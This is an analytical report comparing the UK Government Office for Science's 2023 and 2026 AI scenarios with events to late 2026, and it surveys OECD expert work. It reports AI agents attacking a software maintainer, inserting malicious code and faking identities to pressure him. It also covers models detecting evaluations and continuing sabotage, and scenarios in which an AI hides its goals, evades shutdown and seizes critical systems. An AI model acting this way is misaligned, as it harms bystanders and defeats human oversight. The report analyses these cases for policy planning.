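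Countries cooperate little in all five scenarios, so officials can use them to study what goes wrong without cooperation, but not how much more cooperation would help. That would take a similar scenario with more cooperation, and some of the problems might persist even then. Safety does vary, with scores from 1 to 5. AI Disrupts the Workforce has the highest safety score and still ends in a strong public backlash, which shows readers that safe systems would not solve everything. Readers can't make the same comparison for cooperation, which could bring problems of its own. Governments might all adopt the same bad standard, for example, or restrict access so tightly that a few companies become even more powerful. The second problem is a real possibility if cooperation and controlled access go together, as the experts thought.

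An attempt at cooperation might also fail. Two scenarios have the lowest possible score, and in a world like that British diplomats might achieve very little. Trying could still be worthwhile if it took little money and effort, which would be a good argument for calling it low-regret. But GO-Science's stated reason concerns how much cooperation is needed, not how much money and effort it would take or how likely it is to work.

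The experts' own reasoning is better evidence for cooperation than the scenarios are. They argued that companies develop AI across borders, so safety is more likely if countries agree on safety processes together. This is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the scenarios. To test it, GO-Science would have needed at least one scenario with a cooperation score of 4 or 5 and serious problems left to solve.

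## What do the 2023 scenarios describe, and how do they compare with events since?

GO-Science gave each of its five scenarios for 2030 a few "key turning points in 2025", events that would have helped to bring that scenario about. There are fifteen in total, and because the full report did not come out until April 2025, its first readers could already compare some of them with the news. The year 2030 is still several years away, but as of December 2026 it is fairly clear which of the imagined paths the world has followed.

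### Unpredictable Advanced AI

In this scenario, open-source developers reach the frontier before the big companies. A conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, and only the biggest companies can afford the few available. Open-source developers therefore learn to manage with less computing power. Well-known engineers leave the big companies to join them because they worry about how much power those companies have. In the late 2020s, the developers connect several narrow AI systems to produce agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps without supervision.

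The agents plan ahead, teach themselves to use new software and cooperate with each other. They also pirate software and hijack other people's computers if this helps them finish a task. The big companies catch up within a few weeks, but hostile groups have been watching and use the agents as soon as they come out. Attacks on infrastructure and public services multiply, and by 2030 intelligence services know of terrorists who are using the tools to develop biological weapons. Academics use the same tools to discover vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

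The chip shortage did not happen in this form. According to GO-Science's 2026 report, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and the performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020. Governments deliberately limited who could buy the best chips through export controls, but this did not leave the big American companies short. The danger GO-Science had in mind still exists, because Taiwan still makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

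Agents arrived sooner than in the scenario, and the leading ones came from companies with a lot of computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the experts consulted for the UK government's October 2023 paper thought open-source models would not catch up with the frontier, and so far they have been narrowly right. GO-Science estimated in 2026 that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches the best closed models about three months after their release. It thought this delay made almost no difference to how society adopts AI.

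Three months could matter more for security. Nobody in the scenario has time to prepare, because the most dangerous agents are freely available from the first day. When a closed model comes out first, its developer can watch how people misuse it, and software companies can use it to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers can download an equivalent.

That head start matters less if the attackers use the closed model. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which the attackers used its own model, Claude, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Hostile groups adopted new tools quickly, as GO-Science had imagined, but they did not need an open-source breakthrough to do it.

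Agents have also caused the kind of collateral damage the scenario describes. Anthropic (2026) mentions an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for autonomous agents, that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

A more serious case occurred at AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities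 to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Most of these runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was also involved. Both are closed models, whereas in GO-Science's story the big companies keep their own systems fairly safe and open-source agents do the damage. However, the public could not buy either model in the form that AISI tested, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the companies.

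### AI Disrupts the Workforce

In this scenario, the world has too few data centres in 2025 and prices rise sharply. Developers turn to narrow systems that need less computing power, which also earn them more money. Inflation stays high for longer than expected, making workers expensive compared with AI. By 2030, companies have automated a lot of work in IT, accounting, taxis and freight, with the help of robots and driverless vehicles. Productivity rises and many goods become cheaper, but total employment falls. People protest and strike, though strikes have little effect in sectors that run mostly on machines. The AI systems do what their operators want, so the public is angry about unemployment and poverty rather than safety.

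Inflation in Britain did stay above the Bank of England's target throughout 2025, but the turn towards narrow systems did not happen. AI companies met the demand for computing power by building data centres, and GO-Science counted the planned ones among the largest infrastructure projects in history. The price of using a model fell. Companies also kept improving general-purpose models, which can now do many of the jobs that specialised systems do in the scenario. This could make the effect on employment wider than GO-Science imagined, because the same model can be used for both accounting and customer service.

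So far the measured effect on jobs is small. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an American labour market of more than 150 million workers. Goldman also estimates that construction connected with data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its trend would predict. GO-Science had imagined that delays in building data centres would push developers towards automating particular jobs. In reality, building them has created jobs, at least until construction is finished.

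The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. It may include cuts that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway, and it leaves out people whom companies would once have hired but now don't. The omission may be the bigger problem in Britain, where GO-Science reported in 2026 that hiring had slowed more for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, though it found little robust evidence that AI was the cause. Only about one in four British firms used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. At that level of use, AI is unlikely to have greatly reduced total employment.

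Programming comes closest to the scenario. GO-Science cites an analysis in which 79 per cent of conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, automated a task and 21 per cent helped a person do it. Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Taxi and lorry drivers, who are among the first to lose their jobs in the scenario, are not on that list. AI is still used almost entirely for work done on a computer, so GO-Science seems to have overestimated robots and underestimated general-purpose software.

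### AI "Wild West"

AI improves only moderately in this scenario, but many companies in many countries sell it. Authoritarian governments use AI widely for surveillance and public services, and the resulting data help their developers build some of the most advanced models. British people and small firms buy these models because they are cheap and good at particular tasks. Large companies and the public sector avoid them, and people dispute whether the models are spying on their users. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud so often that the police cannot keep up.

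GO-Science listed three turning points: add-ons for open-source models, designed for phishing and identity theft, appear on the dark web; new platforms for shopping and socialising open before their owners have worked out how to moderate them; and authoritarian states begin to market capable, competitively priced AI around the world.

The point about authoritarian states is the most accurate of the fifteen. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. GO-Science's more conventional attempt to look ahead, in the UK government's October 2023 paper, did much worse. It suggested that Amazon and Apple might enter the frontier market within eighteen months. When GO-Science named the main developers in 2026, it added xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot,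 but not Amazon or Apple. For the paper, officials had looked at which companies had talent and large research budgets. It proved more useful to imagine how American companies might lose their dominance, as officials had to do for the scenario.

Some details were wrong in ways that matter for policy. DeepSeek surprised people with its low training costs, not with an advantage from surveillance data. GO-Science also imagined British customers using commercial services run from abroad, but a firm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. This removes the most obvious route for espionage, though the model could still have hidden flaws or a political slant. A ban on Chinese apps would be effective in GO-Science's scenario, but much less so against models that people have already downloaded.

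The turning points about crime and platforms are harder to judge. Criminals do use AI, but not necessarily open-source tools from the dark web. GO-Science mentions North Korean operatives who used AI to get fraudulent jobs at large American companies, another case Anthropic had reported. GO-Science described the new platforms so loosely that almost any new app might count.

The bigger mistake concerns capability. GO-Science's experts had expected open-source developers to catch up if progress slowed. Progress has been fast, but the gap between open and closed models has narrowed anyway, as GO-Science acknowledged in 2026. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combines strong models with open access, but its developers are a loose community that no government can easily negotiate with or sanction. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, by contrast, are companies with close ties to the Chinese state.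 To prepare for what happened, officials would have had to combine the suppliers from one scenario with the capabilities from the other.

### Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge

In one of the 2023 scenarios, a big technology company launches a system shortly before 2030 that it calls an AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, sets its own sub-goals and manages almost any task without special training. Most people are happy with it. They have capable personal assistants, some employers have shortened the working week, and AI is helping to solve major health problems.

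Evaluators are less happy because they cannot test the system in every possible use, and they don't know whether it behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. It might also be able to get round its guardrails and improve its own code. By this time the economy depends so heavily on the system that pausing it would be difficult. GO-Science thought this scenario had the greatest potential benefits and was also the most likely to end in catastrophe. Some of its experts thought such an outcome implausible by 2030.

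Four turning points lead to this scenario. A new architecture shows that larger models will keep improving, competition between the leading companies speeds up development, firms that use AI to help their workers do better than firms that replace them, and AI produces a medical breakthrough that wins over the public. Competition has continued, and models have kept improving, though the improvement has a different cause. GO-Science found that the largest recent gains came from extra training after the initial training, especially training to reason through a problem before answering. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress in software is ahead of one of GO-Science's two most ambitious scenarios. The other two turning points are hard to check because GO-Science did not say how big a medical breakthrough it meant or how to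 compare the firms.

The UK government's 2023 paper mentioned the possibility that models would recognise when they were being evaluated, and this is already happening. In 2026 AISI warned readers to interpret its results cautiously, partly because models were increasingly aware of being evaluated. It had tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and its Opus 4.7 never did. If Opus 4.7 knew that it was being tested, its result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

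More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That is better than in GO-Science's scenario, where evaluators have little confidence that they could detect deception at all. But the study still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, and next year's models may be able to recognise tests that current models cannot.

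In October 2026 AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in July. Researchers replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Unless the model disbelieved the researchers, a belief that nobody real was involved was probably not the only reason it attacked. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. AISI could not easily tell whether they were safer or just better at recognising a test, the same doubt that GO-Science's fictional evaluators had.

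GO-Science did not consider the opposite mistake, in which a model believes that a real situation is a test. Anthropic found four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model in that position may do real damage because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Teaching models to suspect tests less often would not solve this, and a model that was more suspicious of what it was told might have done better in these cases.

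### AI Disappoints

In the last scenario, companies delay several prominent AI systems in 2025 because the systems keep making factual errors. Investors pull out, many start-ups go bankrupt and there is a brief financial crisis, while the media mock AI companies for promising too much. By 2030 models still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and they usually need close supervision. Many businesses lack the data and skills to use them well. Investors have moved on to fusion energy and quantum computing, and some companies hide that their products contain AI because it might put customers off.

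Members of the public who discussed the scenarios in GO-Science's workshops liked this one best because it did not frighten them and people in it still had their jobs. They disagreed about whether it was realistic. Some remembered earlier technologies that had failed to live up to the hype, and others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing.

Its technical assumptions were soon outdated. Companies were already selling reasoning models when GO-Science published the report in April 2025, and a month later Google released Veo 3, which generates realistic video with matching sound. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. A shortage of good data slows progress in the scenario but has not stopped progress in reality. The UK government's 2023 paper cited an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026.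 In 2026 GO-Science thought that public text might run out before 2030, but that developers might be able to replace it with other kinds of data, including AI-generated data.

There was no crash in 2025. External funding for AI companies grew by 40 per cent in 2024 and by more than 200 per cent in 2025. In June 2026, GO-Science acknowledged talk of a bubble but was fairly relaxed about the danger. It argued that real investment supported the high share prices, that companies had often paid for this investment out of their own earnings, and that a downturn was therefore unlikely to be as bad as the 2008 crash.

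That argument looked weaker by November. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", though the risk it warned of may never lead to a crash. Shareholders take most of the loss when a company funds a failed investment from its own earnings, but if it borrowed the money, its lenders may lose too, and the trouble can spread.

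If a crash does come, it could look quite different from the one in GO-Science's scenario, in which investors leave because the technology does not work. Models could instead keep improving while their developers earn too little to repay their debts. None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with a financial crisis. That combination would be especially difficult for a government, which might have to deal with more cyber-attacks and job losses just as tax revenue fell and AI companies cut their spending on safety.

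GO-Science was more accurate about the obstacles inside businesses. Studies have found that AI can raise productivity by up to 56 per cent on some tasks, but it is uncertain whether and when whole firms or economies will see gains. GO-Science had assumed that businesses would make little use of AI mainly because the models were weak, but many have been slow to adopt very good ones. Individuals have been much keener on AI than in the scenario, where most people are indifferent to it. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

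### What hindsight can test

None of the five scenarios has come true as a whole, but it is fairer to judge them as a set, and together they covered several important developments. In early 2024, an official who had prepared for all five would already have been thinking about cheap Chinese models, agents that harm bystanders and tests that models can detect, none of which was a large practical problem at the time.

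Hindsight is less useful for judging the scenarios that did not happen, because an event can be worth preparing for even if it never occurs. A conflict could have cut off the supply of chips in 2025, and the fact that it didn't does not prove that GO-Science was wrong to include it.

The set's omissions are more informative. The American government hardly appears in the five narratives, though most of the leading developers are American. In 2026, GO-Science described that government's move from an approach centred on safety to one that puts growth first. The move changed what Britain could hope to achieve with its own rules. AI companions are also missing from the narratives. GO-Science had listed people meeting their social needs through AI as an unlikely wildcard, but by 2026 it was reporting several prominent cases of harm among people who had turned to AI for emotional support.

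The lower end of the range was also too low. By mid-2025, models already had abilities that they lack in the AI Disappoints scenario, so any policy tested against it after that was tested against outdated technology. Officials could still use the scenario to think about slow adoption or a loss of investment, but only if they first removed its outdated assumptions about what models can do.

Events can also test the reasoning inside a scenario. GO-Science linked powerful open models to a chip shortage and a community of idealistic developers, and a wide choice of suppliers to slow progress. Both outcomes arrived, at least in part, without their supposed causes. This is a problem for anyone who uses the turning points as warning signs. An official watching for a chip shortage in 2025 would have seen none and might have concluded that strong open models were still a long way off, though DeepSeek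 released one that year.

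## What did the UK change in its 2026 scenarios?

The Government Office for Science published new scenarios on 15 June 2026, replacing a first set whose most cautious scenario described models weaker than those people were already using when it came out. Officials rewrote all five scenarios and the evidence behind them. They kept 2030 as the horizon and added a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario. They worked with AISI and DSIT and used the 2023 method, but with six critical uncertainties instead of five.

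The outside advisers changed as well. GO-Science thanked seven people from Google DeepMind in its October 2023 paper. The sixteen outside experts it thanked in 2026 include only one from Google DeepMind, Shane Legg, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of the others, Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle, are economists, and the new scenarios cover jobs and growth at much greater length.

### Three trajectories, five scenarios

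GO-Science sorts the new scenarios by how fast AI improves, and calls each speed a trajectory. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and beats them in some fields. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything.

| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
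|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open models are about as good as closed ones. A high score for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers. The scores describe what happens, and a 1 is no easier to predict than a 5. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) wrongly describes the axes as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

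In **Slow Burn**, AI writes nearly all code and does routine digital work about as well as a competent assistant. People are still better at strategy, negotiation and original ideas. Progress slowed after 2028 because of limited computing power, the constraints of current designs and a lack of good data on specialised work. A market correction in 2028 bankrupted many start-ups and held back British growth but did not cause a recession. Employers restrict what AI agents may do, and most of the jobs lost are junior ones.

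**Open Frontier** has the same level of capability, but a conflict has disrupted chip supplies and businesses have turned to cheaper open-weight models. Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and AI runs cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown. GO-Science therefore thinks loss of control is possible even at the lowest capability score.

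In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including software projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. Humans still supervise most tasks, partly because of law and custom and partly because there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. Firms mostly use AI to produce more, so unemployment stays stable and wages grow as they did in the 2000s. AI systems are fairly secure, but only because dangerous incidents frightened developers and governments into action.

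**Transformation Economy** has the same technology but a much worse labour market. Two American companies supply most users. Firms let AI agents carry out whole projects, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth that AI would otherwise have brought, and much of the profit goes abroad.

**Take-Off** begins when AI systems automate AI research and rapidly improve themselves. The American government and the leading companies form a partnership that controls the best systems, and allies and the public get access months later. The leading system acquired goals of its own during training. It hides them, and by 2030 it controls critical systems. Unemployment is above recession levels, yet the economy is growing as fast as it did after the Second World War.

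This grouping makes the scenarios easier to compare than the old ones. Officials can compare Slow Burn with Open Frontier, or Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, and see how much depends on factors other than the technology.

### Jobs get their own axis

The 2023 scenarios had a single axis for how much people used AI. In response to peer reviewers' comments, GO-Science separated adoption from labour displacement, because people can use AI everywhere without losing their jobs to it. This change distinguishes Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, two scenarios that are only one point apart on adoption and would have looked much alike on the old axis.

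GO-Science cites estimates that about 70 per cent of British jobs are "exposed" to AI, compared with 60 per cent in advanced economies generally. Exposure only means AI could do or help with some of the tasks in a job. Whether the worker keeps the job depends on how many tasks still need a person, what customers and the law will accept, and whether cheaper products create enough extra demand.

GO-Science also argues that more secure AI may displace more workers, because employers will let a trustworthy system work unsupervised. A successful safety policy could therefore increase unemployment, a risk that was harder to see from the 2023 axes.

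The economics of Take-Off are less convincing. The scenario has even more displacement than Transformation Economy, but growth is rapid because wealthy people spend more and investors put large sums into AI infrastructure, including in Britain. GO-Science doesn't explain why Britain would get this investment boom when the United States guards the best systems and British profits flow abroad even in the milder scenario.

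### "Safety" becomes "Security"

GO-Science explains the safety axis's new title only briefly, saying that it reflects the context more clearly. The AI Safety Institute had changed its name in the same way in February 2025. The axis still covers more than malicious use, which is one of its four parts. The other three concern the systems themselves: whether they pursue the goals their operators intend, whether people can control them and whether anyone can understand their reasoning.

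Bias is not among the four, although GO-Science had named reducing it as a low-regret area in the first set. A department worried about unfair decisions on benefits or visas will have to add that problem to the new scenarios itself.

GO-Science's wording on catastrophe became firmer. In 2023 it wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, and that many experts thought one very unlikely. In its 2026 key findings, it wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", and didn't mention the sceptics. The word "could" still leaves the probability open, and the condition about intervention follows from the policy-off rule.

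### A favourable scenario

In 2023 GO-Science left out good futures, arguing that they weren't credible without new policy. It has now added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, but hasn't explained what was wrong with its earlier argument. The addition is still an improvement, because officials can now use a scenario with capable AI and mostly good outcomes to examine the damage that a badly designed restriction might do.

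The old argument had some basis. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so its government has presumably helped to write these standards, although the GO-Science scenarios are supposed to contain no new British policy. This makes the scenario less useful to an official deciding whether Britain should join such an agreement, because it assumes Britain already has.

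Augmented Growth is also the first scenario in either set to score above 3 for cooperation. Transformation Economy has the same capability and the lowest possible cooperation score, yet its security score is only one point lower. Officials chose these scores, and the two scenarios differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show what cooperation achieves in reality. But the small difference is relevant to anyone who uses the scenarios to argue for international standards. Even in Augmented Growth, governments struggle to confirm that others are complying.

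### Two scenarios merge into Take-Off

To make room, GO-Science merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", because the two scenarios overlapped, and renamed the result "Take-Off". It also cut the scenario's safety score from 4 to 1 to match the narrative.

But the new score also removes some of the doubt. In the 2023 version, readers, like the evaluators, could not tell whether the system was behaving well or only pretending to. Now GO-Science tells readers that the system is deceiving everyone, while the ministers in the story see only isolated incidents and repairs that appear to work. An exercise would be more realistic if participants did not know the security score until the end.

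The merger also lost the combination of high capability and open access found in Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had the highest scores for both. In the new set, open models do best where progress slows. They trail the frontier by about eighteen months in Transformation Economy, and the main developers have stopped releasing them in Take-Off. In reality, the gap had shrunk to about three months by 2026, while progress was fast. Only Augmented Growth continues that trend, with open models partly closing the gap, but there defensive AI contains most large-scale threats. The new set is therefore less useful than the old one for officials who want to prepare for serious misuse of very capable open models.

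The 2026 scenarios handle financial risk better than the 2023 set. In the 2023 scenarios, the crash happened because AI did not work well enough. In Open Frontier, one of the 2026 scenarios, AI works but valuations fall because cheap open models are good enough for most customers, which is a more believable way for investors to lose money.

### Scores that don't match

GO-Science gives two different scores for access in Slow Burn. The score is 3 in the narrative, in both the web version and the PDF, but the annex on changes since the first set of scenarios says it rose from 1 to 2. The 3 fits the narrative slightly better, since prices are low and open models have nearly caught up. The written descriptions of the charts are also inconsistent, putting Slow Burn's security at around 5 instead of 4 and its displacement "just above 0" on an axis that starts at 1.

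These slips hardly affect how anyone would use the scenarios, but comparing scores from different years can be more misleading. AI is much more capable in Open Frontier than in AI "Wild West", although GO-Science writes that it lowered capability from 3 to 1. The score fell because the ends of the scale moved. According to GO-Science, a 1 in the new set still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today" (June 2026).

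### How long a task can AI finish?

One of the main pieces of evidence on capability comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. It measures how long a person would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete on its own about half the time. GO-Science reports that this rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, with early signs that it could reach weeks.

That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, so the length doubled roughly every three months. Elsewhere in the same report, GO-Science gives a doubling time of about seven months across many domains. The slower figure may be an average over a longer period or a wider range of tasks, but the choice of rate greatly affects what counts as a "continuation" of current trends. Starting from 12 hours, a model would reach tasks that take one working month by early 2027 at the faster rate and by the middle of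 2028 at the slower one. Even at the slower rate, it would reach tasks of about two working years by the end of 2030.

In the middle trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take a person "a month or longer". That could include tasks of two years, but it reads like a description of 2028. The slow trajectory has a similar problem. Progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI would already be completing two-month tasks at the seven-month rate, but the annex on trajectories describes AI completing tasks that take people days. Agents were already doing some tasks of that length by late 2026.

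GO-Science writes that the scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any one benchmark. It had reasons to be careful. A model that fails half the time is little use to most employers, software is unusually well suited to AI, and progress may slow if computing power stops growing so quickly. This caution is sensible for office work in general, but the scenario passages on task length are about software and similar fields, where METR's measure applies best.

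### The capability floor and the mathematics of late 2026

At the low end of the capability axis, AI systems in 2030 support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". This is meant to be the minimum capability that officials should prepare for.

Some evidence against it appeared on 20 May 2026, less than four weeks before GO-Science published the scenarios, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The report's reference list includes a paper that officials looked up that same day, so they were still working on it. By then it was probably too late to rethink an axis that experts had already reviewed.

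Much bigger results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 at once. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless a large class of famously hard problems can also be solved efficiently. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, certified the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof relied on a completely new and "bizarre" construction, so the model had done more than combine known techniques.

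On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found it with the company's models, which produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations, so evidently more than one company could do this kind of work. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different numerical bounds.

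Then, in papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the model found a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous changes of shape but not smooth ones. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists.

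These are breakthroughs by any ordinary standard, but it is less clear whether AI drove them "autonomously", which GO-Science defines as without direct human oversight. The Riemann proof is the weakest example of autonomy. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One of the two routes to the Poincaré result also relies on human work, a tool that Morrison developed with two colleagues (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026), but Lean checked the other route.

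People also chose at least some of the problems. When OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems in August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes him adding that there were no Millennium Prize problems "yet" (the Riemann hypothesis is one of these).

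GO-Science describes this way of working well, but in its middle trajectory, where humans "provide high-level direction" and AI works autonomously within those limits. Its examples of fields in which AI outperforms experts are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation in the slow trajectory, with mathematics replacing optimisation in the middle one. In mathematics, then, the results of late 2026 fit a level that GO-Science imagined for around 2029 or 2030, and the floor was out of date less than four months after publication.

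### What the proofs leave open

Mathematics is also where GO-Science would have expected AI to do best. GO-Science distinguishes verifiable domains, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct, from open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer or fixed procedure. Proofs written in Lean are clearly verifiable. Developers can train models more efficiently in verifiable domains because the feedback is reliable.

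The distinction is not entirely clear, because finding a proof has a definite test of success but no fixed procedure. It can take a lot of creativity, as the Unique Games proof did. GO-Science also included an inability to produce original insights in its description of the slow trajectory, and the proofs are evidence against that. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can run a negotiation, design a welfare reform or decide which scientific question is worth asking.

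Explaining a result is also open-ended, and the models did it badly. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was almost impossible to read without help from AI and that its citations were often irrelevant. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". But human experts did manage to make sense of an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported in October 2026.

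GO-Science wrote that AGI might arrive before 2030 if, among other possibilities, AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify carries over to tasks that are hard to verify. AI's results in mathematics show how far it has come on the easy-to-verify tasks. If that skill carries over, the middle trajectory is already too cautious. Otherwise, AI could outperform every mathematician and still be unable to replace an office manager.

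That second world would also need a combination of scores that the new set lacks. No scenario pairs capable AI with low adoption, because GO-Science generally assumed that better systems lead to more use. It concedes that legal, organisational and cultural obstacles could prevent this. The combination looks quite realistic, since most British firms still did not use AI in 2026. Officials could create most of such a scenario by raising Slow Burn's capability score to 3 and keeping its cautious employers and falling investment.

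### Is 2029 too late for Take-Off?

In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, now expects something similar sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

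The two dates are not directly comparable, because GO-Science did not estimate how likely Take-Off was and could have chosen 2029 simply to fit the story in before 2030. The year also looked early enough in June, since before the November update even the author who expected automated AI research soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The new forecast could easily be wrong. It relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and its authors changed their minds a lot in a short time. But GO-Science meant Take-Off to be the extreme case. If informed forecasters think there is a substantial chance of reaching the same level of capability more than a year earlier, the scenarios no longer cover the fast end of the range.

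The difference in dates would change the result of some stress tests. Suppose Parliament passed a law in 2027 that required companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models from the middle of 2028. The law would be in force before Take-Off on GO-Science's dates, but would come too late if the AI Futures Project is right. Officials can test for this by setting Take-Off in 2027 instead, since little else in the scenario depends on the year.

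## How have the OECD and other governments approached the same question?

While British officials were preparing their paper for the November 2023 summit, the OECD was assembling its Expert Group on AI Futures, which it had announced in July. The co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The OECD sought people with different positions in the debates about AI, and by June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

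Other governments took part from early on. The OECD lists officials from Britain, Slovakia, Israel and the European Commission among those at the group's September 2023 meeting, along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk. The group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what somebody said but not who said it. As with GO-Science's unnamed experts, readers therefore can't tell whether an opinion came from a company, an academic or an official.

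GO-Science chose not to organise its 2023 paper around artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) reports a broad consensus among experts that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI. According to the OECD, some of the group's members argued in June 2024 for a separate strand of work on what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought AGI already got too much attention, partly because big technology companies used it to attract funding. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and the rest stay much as they are. The OECD's 2026 paper includes several futures of this kind.

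### The 2023 survey

In August 2023 the OECD began to survey the group about 131 items that might matter in the future: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next ten to twenty years if they had the political will. A risk scored 0 for actionability if governments could do nothing meaningful about it, and 10 if they could almost certainly remove nearly all of it.

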